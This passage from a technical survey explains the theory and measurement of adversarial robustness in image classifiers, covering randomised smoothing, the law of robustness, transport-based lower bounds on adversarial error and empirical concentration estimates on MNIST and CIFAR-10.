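To derive the formula, suppose an attacker moves x by a vector v. All the noisy copies shift by v, which can lower the probability that they land in the region with label A. The ratio of their density after the shift to their density before it depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of v, and it increases in that direction. Among regions with initial probability p_A, the one that loses the most probability therefore consists of the points farthest back along v, which form a half-space with its border perpendicular to v. Its probability falls from p_A to Φ(Φ^{-1}(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖v‖ is below the certified radius.

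This is the formula from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality with the sign of the shift reversed, and half-spaces are again the extremal sets. Here a single vector shifts the whole noise distribution, whereas in the isoperimetric inequality each point can move in its own best direction.

The same calculation shows that σΦ^{-1}(p_A(x)), as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Using it as the score of a classifier with two labels gives

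FR(ε) ≤ P(σΦ^{-1}(p_A(X)) ≤ ε given X in C').

The defender can estimate the right-hand side by sampling, without knowing the network's internals. For σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 at p_A = 0.9 and 1.16 at p_A = 0.99. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

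Smoothing removes the stripes described at the start of this section. If σ is at least τ, the noisy copies of any input fall into the stripes about 1% of the time, so the smoothed classifier never returns the stripes' label. This helps if the stripes are errors, but smoothing would also erase a real class of the same shape. Lange and colleagues point out that, for nonlinear classifiers, enough noise to remove small fragile regions may also introduce many new errors.

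The guarantee is much weaker against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. In 150,528 dimensions, a change of 8/255 to every pixel has Euclidean length 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2 per pixel. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so this noise would hide most of the image.

### Training with a guarantee

Smoothing certifies one input at a time. Theoretical work in 2025 and 2026 has tried to guarantee, before training, that the classifier will be both accurate and robust. Fitting a polynomial to the labels is a standard way to learn regions with a small surface area under Gaussian data. But the fitted polynomial can have a much larger border than the region it approximates, as the product of 100 coordinates shows. In 2025, Lange and Vasilyan found a method that avoids this when the best classifier is a half-space.

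Lange and colleagues extend the guarantee to all regions with boundary ratio K. For standard Gaussian data, their algorithm returns a classifier with at most a fraction O(Kr) of the data within distance r of its border. Its error rate exceeds that of the best classifier with boundary ratio K by at most a chosen amount η.

The algorithm fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a for the size of a perturbation. It requires, approximately, that Q never changes faster in x than it increases in a. If this holds exactly, the score Q(x + v, 0) after any perturbation v of length at most r lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). Keeping these two values close together on average makes the score robust, and the algorithm avoids the NP-hard search for the worst perturbation. It then picks a random threshold between 0 and 1 to turn the score into a label. The threshold rarely falls between the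 two values, so few inputs lie near the border.

The running time grows roughly like d^{K²/η²} for small r, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. With K = 1 and η = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, so the method is not practical for images. Lange and colleagues also describe another 2026 approach, testable sanitization, which takes an existing classifier and either rejects it or returns a similar one with few inputs near its border. It works for any data distribution, but its guaranteed radius is smaller by a factor of about √d. They consider robustness guarantees for large modern systems far from achievable.

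### The law of robustness

The upper bound from the score is only useful if L is small. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a "universal law of robustness", which limits how small L can be for a model of a given size. Suppose that a model with N adjustable parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions, that the labels contain random noise, and that the model's average squared error on them is lower than the noise level by η. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

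L ≥ η·√(nd/N).

To keep L constant, the model therefore needs about nd parameters, although about n are often enough to fit the labels.

The theorem assumes bounded parameters and isoperimetric data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) restates isoperimetry as the condition that a bounded L-Lipschitz function differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian data scaled to a typical length of 1 satisfy this with c = 1. The proof combines this condition with a count of the available functions.

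1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data. On isoperimetric data its values stay within about L/√d of their mean, so it has little room to follow the noise in the labels.
2. The chance that it matches the noise in n independent examples to the extent η is therefore at most about exp(−η²nd/L²), up to a constant in the exponent.
3. A model with N bounded parameters can represent about e^N noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the noise, N must be at least about η²nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

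The factor d comes from assuming isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped that assumption and obtained a lower bound of order η·√(n/N) for bounded data.

Several papers extended the law in 2026. For a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, N is about md, so the lower bound on L is about √(n/m). Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that this holds even if the weights are unbounded, when one cannot count functions by counting parameter values. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and similar activations. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a flat sheet. At most points of that sheet no other neuron causes a bend, so the change in slope there gives the neuron's effective weight. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, that change is at most 2L. This bounds the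 effective weights, so the functions can be counted again. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate the law.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes other assumptions. The same rate holds for suitably scaled log-concave data, with a loss that depends only on log d, if the model is not too large relative to the number of examples. The paper also covers data from several dissimilar clusters, models with several outputs, and sequentially dependent examples. Its constants are explicit but far from sharp. The bound has a leading factor of 1/512, so for 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, the size of MNIST, it exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 180 parameters. The law is therefore useful for understanding how L scales with model size, but not for estimating L for a particular network.

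A model's size also doesn't guarantee that it is robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which are random networks where only the output weights are trained. By their measure of sensitivity, no number of parameters makes these models robust.

A large L does not necessarily mean a high fooling rate either, because a score can be steep in places that attackers never use. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces L with the average distance from an input to the border. For a finite set of classifiers, N is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set. The paper proves that if N is at least n and the data have a typical length of 1, a classifier that fits noisy labels has an average distance of at most about √(N/(nd)). When N is close to n, this bound is of order 1/√d, and the paper concludes that high robustness requires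 N to be of order nd.

On Gaussian data, however, if each of two labels covers half of the data, the isoperimetric inequality implies that the average distance to the border is at most 0.80/√d for a model of any size. A larger model can reach an average distance of order 1 only if one label covers an exponentially small share of the data. The classifier would then give almost every input the same label and memorise small exceptions around individual training examples. The result of von Berg and colleagues also applies to data in several clusters. A robust classifier can give different clusters different labels, but it must still give nearly all inputs within each cluster the same label.

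## Where the isoperimetric bounds give no information

The lower bounds on fooling that start from the error rate p give no information when a classifier makes no errors on a class, nor do the bounds for the cube and the sphere when the density factor, a class's relative peak density, is very large. In both cases, whether a robust classifier exists depends on how the classes are positioned relative to one another.

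### Matching inputs from two classes

Suppose two classes are equally likely and have distributions P₁ and P₂. If an input from one class is at most 2ε from an input from the other, an attacker with budget ε can move either input to their midpoint. The midpoint can have only one label, as in the earlier example of two classes in the cube, so the attacker can cause an error on at least one of the two inputs. Let M be the largest share of the first class that can be matched with an equal share of the second using only such pairs. Every classifier fails on at least one input of each pair, so its adversarial error is at least M/2.

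Finding the best pairing is an optimal-transport problem. A move of up to 2ε has cost 0 and a longer move has cost 1, whereas in the Wasserstein distance the cost is proportional to the length of the move. The minimum total cost here is therefore 1 − M. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal used a 0–1 cost of this kind to bound the adversarial error in 2019, and Pydi and Jog did so at about the same time. Dohmatob's *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the bound to more general attacks.

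M/2 is also the lowest adversarial error that a classifier can achieve. By Strassen's theorem, 1 − M is the supremum of P₁(A) − P₂(A^{2ε}) over all closed sets A. If a set A attains this supremum, we can build a classifier that labels points in A^ε as class 1 and all other points as class 2. An input in A stays inside A^ε after any move of length at most ε, and an input outside A^{2ε} stays outside A^ε. The classifier can therefore fail only on class 1 inputs outside A and class 2 inputs inside A^{2ε}. The share of class 1 outside A and the share of class 2 inside A^{2ε} add up to M, so the adversarial error is at most M/2. If no set attains the supremum, sets that come close to it give errors close to M/2.

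Dohmatob's printed formula pairs only inputs at most ε apart. This gives a valid lower bound on the error, but the bound can be below the lowest achievable error. For example, if each class is a single point and the two points are 1.5ε apart, the formula gives a bound of zero, but the attacker can move both points to their midpoint, so no classifier does better than 50%.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, describe how later work extended the transport formula to more than two classes. In the extended version, the attacker moves inputs from several classes to a common point. If one input from each of three classes can reach the same point, a classifier under attack can label at most one of them correctly, so the lowest achievable error can be as high as two thirds.

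### Two Gaussian classes

Let the two classes follow N(m, σ²I) and N(−m, σ²I), where the vector m has length |m|. For budgets up to |m|, the lowest adversarial error of any classifier is

Φ(−(|m| − ε)/σ).

No classifier does better, because the attacker can shift every input by ε towards the mean of the other class. This produces two Gaussians whose means are |m| − ε from the origin, and the formula gives the lowest error any classifier can achieve in telling them apart. A classifier with a flat border through the origin, perpendicular to m, attains this bound. The signed distance of an input from this border, counted as positive on the correct side, is normal with mean |m| and standard deviation σ. The attacker succeeds when this distance is at most ε, which happens with the stated probability.

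Dohmatob makes the shifting argument for any norm and notes that a single vector then fools every classifier on a fraction of the inputs. The derivation allows the shift that makes the classes hardest to tell apart, but the printed corollary uses the one that leaves them easiest to tell apart, so its bound is weaker than necessary.

For Gaussian classes, the isoperimetric inequality gives the same values, because the classes overlap and even the best classifier makes some errors. If we discard every input on the wrong side of the border, the flat border makes no errors on the remaining data, so p = 0 and the isoperimetric bound is zero at every budget. Yet the lowest achievable error barely changes, as the table shows for |m| = 3σ.

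| Lowest adversarial error of any classifier | ε = 0 | ε = σ | ε = 2σ | ε = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes | 0.13% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| The same classes without the overlap | 0 | 2.1% | 15.8% | 49.9% |

The second row follows from the same shift, after which the two trimmed classes overlap in a strip of width 2ε and every classifier must fail on half of the overlapping share.

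At ε = 3σ, the attacker can turn both Gaussian classes into the same distribution. In 784 dimensions, this budget is about 11% of the length of a typical input. For larger budgets, a classifier that gives every input the same label is better than the flat border, because its error stays at 50%. Dohmatob points out that the best classifier without attacks need not be the best under attack, which is the case for these classes once ε exceeds |m|.

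The formula does not contain the dimension, but |m| may grow with it. If every coordinate of m is σ/2, then |m| is 14σ for d = 784. A classifier can then have an adversarial error of only 0.003% against a budget of 10σ, which is about a third of a typical input's length. High dimension therefore makes attacks that are small relative to the inputs unavoidable only if the distance between the classes grows more slowly than the length of the inputs.

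Under the maximum norm, the attacker moves each coordinate of m towards zero by up to ε. If m′ is the vector that remains, the lowest adversarial error is Φ(−|m′|/σ), by the same two-sided argument with a border perpendicular to m′. With |m| = 3σ and d = 784 as before, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes by changing each coordinate by 0.107σ if the difference is spread evenly over all coordinates, but must change a coordinate by 3σ if the difference lies entirely in that one.

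### Separated classes and finite samples

If every input of one class is more than 2ε from every input of the other, there are no pairs to match and M = 0. A classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class is then perfectly robust, because an input moved by at most ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from any other. This holds for any number of classes, as long as every two are this far apart, and whether or not the altered input resembles the data.

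The transport formula requires the two distributions, but in practice only samples are available. On a sample, one can link every two inputs of different classes that are at most 2ε apart, then use a standard matching algorithm to find the largest set of disjoint pairs. In high dimension, the result can be badly wrong. With 1,000 inputs from each of the two Gaussian classes, |m| = 3σ and d = 784, two inputs from different classes are typically 40σ apart, and the closest of the million pairs are about 35σ apart. Based on the sample, a perfectly robust classifier therefore appears to exist for budgets up to about 17σ, although the true lowest error reaches 50% at 3σ. Dohmatob cites a result by Harel and Mannor that the number of inputs needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

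Kim and Kwon prove two central limit theorems for estimates of this kind. One describes how the estimate fluctuates around its own expected value, so it does not reveal a systematic error like the one in the example. The other compares a smoothed version of the estimate with its counterpart for the full distribution.

A rougher bound needs only the Wasserstein distance W between the classes, which is the smallest average distance achievable when every point in one class is paired with a point in the other. In that pairing, at most a fraction W/(2ε) of the pairs can be more than 2ε apart, so the adversarial error is at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)). For example, if W = 4, a budget of ε = 4 guarantees an error of at least 25%.

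### Enlarged handwritten digits

The density factor usually changes with the number of pixels, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of high dimension. Shafahi and colleagues separated the two by enlarging MNIST images, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, an image has 3,136 pixels instead of 784 but contains the same information.

Suppose that, for every classifier of the original images, a random image of some class has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least q. Shafahi and colleagues prove that the same then holds for every classifier of the enlarged images, with bε in place of ε. The converse also holds. The proof of each direction converts a classifier for one image size into a classifier for the other.

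- Any classifier of enlarged images also gives a classifier of original images, which enlarges its input first. A perturbation of length ε becomes one of length bε. Since some perturbation of length ε fools the combined classifier on a share q of the inputs, a perturbation of length bε must fool the classifier inside it.
- Any classifier of original images gives a classifier of enlarged images, which first averages each block. Averaging b² values shrinks a perturbation's length by a factor of at least b. A perturbation of length bε therefore reaches the inner classifier with length at most ε.

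Enlarging an image also multiplies its length by b, so the limit on robustness relative to that length does not depend on the number of pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on enlarged digits was much easier to fool than one trained on the originals. The theorem rules out the data as the reason, so the weakness must come from training. For networks trained on adversarial examples, each doubling of the image's width doubled the perturbation needed to fool them, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. The researchers suspect that these networks operate near the theoretical limit, but the scaling is only weak evidence for this, because networks that reach a tenth of the limit at every size would scale the same way.

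Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, and their input dimensions are nearly the same (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to CIFAR-10's more varied images, which should give it a lower density factor. The comparison shows that dimension alone cannot explain the difference. But they did not measure the density factor, and the comparison does not isolate it because the datasets also differ in the distance between classes and the difficulty of the task.

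### Two meanings of "concentrated"

Pal and colleagues state their necessary condition for a robust classifier, mentioned earlier, in terms of small volumes. They call a distribution q on a d-dimensional space (V, ε, δ)-concentrated if there is a set S with

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and vol(S) ≤ V·e^{−dε}.

Pal and colleagues use "concentrated" in nearly the opposite sense from concentration of measure. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere is highly concentrated in the older sense, which makes attacks possible. In Pal and colleagues' sense it is the least concentrated distribution of all, and concentrated data may permit a robust classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call Pal and colleagues' property "localized" to avoid confusion, and the rest of this section does the same.

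Data can be localized and still satisfy an isoperimetric inequality. For example, a Gaussian distribution confined to a 784-dimensional subspace of a larger space is localized because it occupies zero volume in the larger space, but the Gaussian inequality still holds within the subspace. Localization therefore makes the bounds based on density uninformative, but not those based on the error rate.

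If a classifier has an adversarial error of at most δ at budget ε, then at least one class is (V, ε, δ)-localized, where V is the volume of that class's decision region. If the K classes are equally likely, all of them are (V, ε, Kδ)-localized, where V is now the volume of the largest decision region. The proof assumes that ε is at most 0.1 and that the data lie in the unit ball, at least 0.1 from its surface.

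The condition is easier to meet than an exponentially small volume suggests. Data at least 0.1 from the surface of the unit ball lie in a ball of radius 0.9, which for d = 784 has about 10^{-36} of the unit ball's volume. If two classes are uniform over this smaller ball, both are localized even with V equal to half the volume of the unit ball, but no classifier can tell them apart.

Without the margin at the surface, a robust classifier can exist even when the classes have large volumes. Cutting the unit cube in half parallel to a face and removing a layer slightly thicker than 2ε around the cut leaves two slabs more than 2ε apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. Each slab has a volume of nearly ½ − ε, regardless of the dimension.

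### A sufficient condition

The stronger condition of Pal and colleagues adds separation. The data are (ε, δ, γ)-strongly concentrated, or strongly localized, if each class k with distribution q_k has a set S_k such that

q_k(S_k) ≥ 1 − δ and q_k(the union of S_j^{2ε} over all other classes j) ≤ γ.

If S_k contains nearly all of class k, and little of class k lies within 2ε of another class's set, then some classifier has an adversarial error of at most δ + γ. This classifier gives label k to the points within ε of S_k and of no other set, and an arbitrary label to all remaining points. An input in S_k that lies more than 2ε from all the other sets keeps its label after any move of length ε. When δ and γ are both zero, the classes are separated.

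The proof uses only the separation of the sets, while the necessary condition concerns only volume. The guaranteed error may also exceed the minimum. For the two Gaussian classes with |m| = 3σ and ε = σ, if S₁ and S₂ are the half-spaces at distance ε on either side of the border, then δ + γ = 4.6%, twice the true minimum.

The 2ε in the definition cannot be replaced with ε, although Pal and colleagues hope that a different construction could allow this. Two tiny classes 1.5ε apart would satisfy the relaxed condition with δ = γ = 0, but an attacker can move inputs from both classes to the same midpoints, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 50%.

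They expect photographs to meet the separation condition, since a small change does not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. If so, a robust classifier exists, but the theorem gives no method for finding it from examples. They note that the sets may be so complicated that learning them is computationally hard.

### Data near subspaces

An example by Pal and colleagues shows that robustness is possible even if the classes cross. The inputs lie in the cube where every coordinate is between −1 and 1. Class 1 is uniform over the thin slab where |x₁| ≤ e^{−α}/2, class 2 is uniform over the slab where |x₂| ≤ e^{−α}/2, and the two classes are equally likely. The slabs meet at a right angle, and only a small part of each lies near the crossing. Pal and colleagues construct a classifier with an adversarial error of at most

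e^{−α}/2 + 2ε,

whatever the dimension. For α = 5 and ε = 0.05, this is 10.3%.

As the slabs become infinitely thin, the transport formula gives a lowest achievable error of exactly ε, or 5% in the example. A classifier attains this by labeling every point with |x₂| ≤ ε as class 2 and everything else as class 1. Under attack, it makes no errors on class 2 and errs only on the share 2ε of class 1 with |x₂| ≤ 2ε. The lower bound comes from pairing a class 1 input at |x₂| = t with a class 2 input at |x₁| = 2ε − t, keeping all other coordinates equal. The two inputs are at most 2ε apart, and these pairs cover a share 2ε of each class.

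For data near several subspaces, Pal and colleagues also build a practical classifier. It stores training images, which define the polytope of all vectors whose inner product with every stored image is between −1 and 1. The classifier multiplies the input by a fixed factor, finds the nearest point of the polytope, and takes a vote among the stored images whose inner product with that point is 1 or −1. All inputs whose nearest points lie on the same face get the same label. These inputs form a polyhedron, which can extend much farther in some directions than in others.

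On MNIST images scaled to length 1, this classifier was about 97% accurate. Pal and colleagues compared it with randomised smoothing, which could certify fewer than 10% of the images at budgets above about 0.06. They also attacked the smoothed network with perturbations that stayed inside the polyhedra, and its accuracy fell below 10% at a budget of about 0.4. This test favours the subspace classifier, because its label cannot change inside these polyhedra. The comparison shows that the two methods protect against different perturbations, but it doesn't show that either is more robust.

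### Photographs at higher resolution

Enlarging an image of a digit adds pixels but no detail, whereas a real photograph with more pixels also has more detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with high-resolution images and reduced them to several smaller sizes. Their datasets contain images of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), images of dishes of food (Food-30) and the output of ten image generators (ResynthDB).

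A box that encloses the images of a class, aligned with the principal directions of the data, gives an estimate of the class's volume. For VegSeed, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical side of this box shrank from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. For a class that fills so little of the space, the cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee until the mean squared change per pixel value reaches about 0.93, out of a possible 1. Actual attacks needed a mean squared change between about one ten-thousandth and one millionth, or even less.

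The volumes are rough estimates. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 colour values, and for two of the datasets Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had only a few hundred originals per class. They rotated, cropped and filtered these to produce at least 30,000 images per class. Some directions may look thin only because the sample is small. The box around the whole VegSeed dataset also shrank, from a typical side of 0.65 to 0.10, so much of the localization reflects the similarity of neighbouring pixels in all photographs and is weak evidence that the classes are well separated.

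Attacks still became easier at higher resolution. The table gives the perturbation sizes at which projected gradient descent fooled 90% of the correctly classified images, for the most robust network at each resolution. The lengths are calculated from the mean squared changes.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 by 64 | Mean squared change, 400 by 400 | Euclidean length, 64 by 64 | Euclidean length, 400 by 400 |
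|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

The Euclidean length of the perturbation grows with resolution on all three datasets, but by a factor of at most 2.7. The length of the images grows by a factor of about 6.25, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the image.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause this trend. The averaging argument for enlarged digits is evidence that the networks do. A classifier of 256 by 256 images can average each 4 by 4 block and pass the result to the best 64 by 64 network. To fool this classifier, a perturbation needs a mean squared change at least as large as at the lower resolution, which for Food-30 is 0.00032. For the best network trained directly at 256 by 256, 0.000087 was enough. The comparison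 assumes that the smaller network handles averaged images as well as the interpolated ones it was trained on, and the smaller network may also be less accurate. Still, a higher resolution cannot by itself lower the relative perturbation that the best possible classifier withstands.

They also extend the cube theorem to attackers who want one particular label. If the decision region for that label has volume at least V₀, an extra Euclidean budget of about √(log(1/V₀)/π) is enough, where log is the natural logarithm. For V₀ = 1/1,000, this is about 1.5 in any dimension. The theorem assumes that the density factor stays bounded as the dimension grows, but their own volume estimates contradict this assumption. In their experiments, however, targeted attacks needed only modestly more distortion than untargeted ones, and the gap mostly narrowed as resolution increased.

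### Attacks that leave the data

One objection to relying on localization is that an attacker does not have to stay near the data. Shafahi and colleagues point out that attackers often add a little noise to move off the thin set that contains the images, then search for an adversarial example from there.

The cube theorem applies to the noisy images but may still guarantee nothing useful. Suppose a class is flat in 1,000 of 3,072 directions, and the noise changes each of these coordinates by up to 0.05 either way. The class is then 0.1 thick in each flat direction, so the density factor is at least 10^{1000}. The theorem gives no guarantee until the perturbation budget reaches about 27, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points of the cube. The transport formula also already allows perturbations that move images outside the support of the data. If the classes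 are more than 2ε apart, the nearest-class rule classifies these perturbed images correctly too.

The objection is much stronger against trained networks. Suppose each input has two coordinates, where x₁ is 3 for one class and −3 for the other, and x₂ is always zero. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ has its border at distance 3 from every input. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 30x₂ gives the same labels on all the data, but its border is only 3/√901, or about 0.1, away. The gradient for the weight on x₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is zero for every training example. Ordinary training by gradient descent therefore leaves that weight unchanged, as it does any large initial weights a network has in directions the data do not use.

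In this example, the defender can fix the weakness by discarding x₂ or by adding noise to it during training. For photographs, nobody knows the exact set to project onto. Shafahi and colleagues list defences that tried to clean the input with auto-encoders or generative models before classifying it, and later attacks broke them.

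## Measurements on image data and trained networks

Nobody can compute the fooling rate FR(ε) of a large network exactly, but experiments can bound it from both sides. An attack's success rate at budget ε is a lower bound, and the share of images that a method such as randomised smoothing does not certify at that budget is an upper bound. Comparing a network with an isoperimetric limit also requires the smallest expansion that the data distribution allows, which researchers have to estimate from samples.

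### Attack success as a lower bound

A weak attack can make a network look much safer than it is. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In a large study that they cite, AutoAttack lowered almost all the originally published robustness figures. The leaderboard reports clean accuracy, the accuracy without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The measured adversarial error is one minus the robust accuracy.

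In late 2020, RobustBench listed 45 networks for CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Four published defences had clean accuracies of about 90% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. A network released by Aleksander Madry and colleagues in 2018 had a published adversarial error of about 53%, which AutoAttack raised to 56%.

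AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. For five of the listed networks, the attacks in the original papers found slightly more, but the difference was always below 0.1 percentage points. This agreement suggests that the figures for the better defences are fairly stable, though a new attack could still lower them.

### Noisy copies of one image

Ford and colleagues tested the Gaussian inequality on noisy copies of real photographs. They used three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally, one on adversarial examples and one on images with Gaussian noise. For ImageNet, they trained the Inception v3 network with and without noise.

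Their first experiment measured the distance from each clean test image to the nearest error. For each image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. If the errors form a half-space, its border is 2.33σ from the clean image. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1. For most images, the distance they found was close to the half-space prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

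In one example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet panda picture "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. A half-space containing 0.1% of the noisy copies would be 0.246 from the clean image, and an attack aimed at the poodle label found an error at 0.189. Both distances are small compared with the typical length of the noise, about 31, so the half-space prediction had the right scale. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error, "indri", at a distance of 0.024. A half-space that close would contain 38% of the noisy copies. The poodle errors alone therefore give little information about the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

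In a CIFAR-10 example, Ford and colleagues give a predicted distance of 0.081, while the attack found an error at 0.159. But their stated error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 gives a prediction of 0.115, and 0.081 would fit a rate of 2.1%. The error found was farther away than either prediction. This is consistent with the isoperimetric inequality, which does not bound the distance from the clean image.

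The inequality does limit the distances from the noisy copies to the nearest error, which the second experiment measured. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 search steps from each copy and took the median distance to the errors found. If the network mislabels a share p < 1/2 of the copies, the true median is at most −σΦ^{-1}(p). For all five networks, the measured medians were close to this limit. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10 mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. Because the search may miss the nearest error, the true medians may be farther below the limit.

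This tests the inequality around one image at a time, because p is the error rate on noisy copies of that image. The ordinary test error does not determine p.

The inequality applies to each image separately, so an error rate averaged over the dataset does not give a limit for every image. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 still mislabelled 22.5% of the noisy test images. If it mislabelled 22.5% of the noisy copies of every image, at least half of the copies of each would lie within 0.11 of an error. But the average would be the same if the network mislabelled every copy of some images and no copies of the others, and the inequality would then give no limit for the images with no mislabelled copies.

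In the experiments, the rate at which a network fails in noise explains why errors are so close to the images, but not why that rate is so high. An error set can contain a noticeable share of the noisy copies and almost none of the photographs, because noise moves an image in directions in which photographs hardly vary.

Ford and colleagues also suggest using noise to check defences. They tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, denoising and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this test would have revealed their weakness without a stronger attack. A defence that works can also fail the check, as Madry and colleagues' MNIST network did. It became more robust to small perturbations but no more accurate in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to error regions that do not resemble half-spaces.

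### Estimating concentration from samples

For the data distribution itself, one has to find the smallest ε-expansion of any set with probability p. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this that needs only a sample of images.

Searching over all sets would fail because one possible set consists of tiny boxes, one around each image in 5% of the training data. If no other training image is within ε of a box, this set appears to hold 5% of the data and not to grow when expanded by ε. But new images would almost never fall in the boxes, so the true probability of the set is close to zero.

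The method therefore searches a restricted family of sets. The family must be simple enough that, for every set in it and for every expansion of such a set, the share of the sample is within some small δ of the true probability. Let h(p) be the smallest probability of an expansion within the family, among sets of probability at least p, and let ĥ(p) be the same minimum measured on the sample. Then

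h(p − δ) − δ ≤ ĥ(p) ≤ h(p + δ) + δ.

The left side holds because a set that contains a fraction p of the sample has a true probability of at least p − δ, and the fraction of the sample in its expansion is at most δ below the expansion's true probability. The right side follows in the same way.

The condition on the expansions rules out many natural families. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets defined by neural networks, but nobody knows how to control the expansions of such sets, and the results on training images did not generalize to new images. They then used sets consisting of everything outside T boxes for the maximum norm, and unions of T balls for Euclidean distance. They prove that the estimate converges to the true minimum over all sets as T grows, provided that the sample contains at least T⁴ images. With the 40 boxes they used for CIFAR-10, T⁴ is 2.56 million, while the dataset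 has 60,000 images. They note that T² images are enough for slower convergence, but neither result gives the accuracy at a particular T.

Even within the family, finding the best set exactly is too hard, so they used a heuristic.

1. Rank the training images by their distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in dense groups come first.
2. Sort the densest images into T clusters and enclose each cluster in a box.
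3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error set, and adjust the number of clustered images until this set holds the required share p.

The errors then lie away from the dense groups, so their expansion reaches few images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting set contained 5.94% of the test images, and its expansion by 8/255 contained 18.13%. The expansion contained only 13.69% of the training images, and the difference is due to overfitting. The overfitting grew with the number of boxes, T, so T was chosen based on results on the test images.

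These results limit how much concentration can explain. A classifier that is wrong on this set and right everywhere else has an error rate of 5.94% and an adversarial error of 18.13%, so no theorem based on the error rate alone can prove that a classifier with this error rate must have a higher adversarial error. The true minimum adversarial error may be lower.

Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 12.7%, so Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with 12.7% as the required share. The set they found grew from 14.22% to 29.21% when expanded, while the network's published adversarial error was 52.96%. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the set grew from 1.35% to 8.28%, and the corresponding network's adversarial error was 10.70%. They concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit and the CIFAR-10 network was not.

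### Half-spaces expand much less

The first of these conclusions did not last. Prescott and colleagues searched half-spaces instead of boxes and found error sets that grow far less.

A half-space suits this search because a short formula gives its distance from any image in every ℓ_q norm, and because it has few parameters to overfit. In the maximum norm, a good half-space has a border that cuts across a direction in which the images vary a lot, and the sum of its absolute weights is small. The algorithm takes each principal direction of the data and raises its entries to various powers, which shifts weight towards a few pixels or spreads it more evenly. It then keeps the half-space whose expansion contains the fewest training images.

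The choice of family matters a lot on the simulated Gaussian data described earlier. With ε = 1, the half-space search came within one percentage point of the known minimum after about 1,000 samples. The box method returned a set that grows from 6% to 90%, when the minimum for a set of that size is about 30%.

The table compares the two methods on held-out images. Each entry gives the share of images in the error set, then the share in its expansion.

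| Dataset and maximum-norm budget | Outside a union of boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

An expansion is never smaller than the original set, so for an error rate of 5.22% on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, the true minimum lies between 5.22% and about 6.28%. The upper figure is close to the 6.4% that the Gaussian formula gave earlier for a 5% error rate and similar pixel values.

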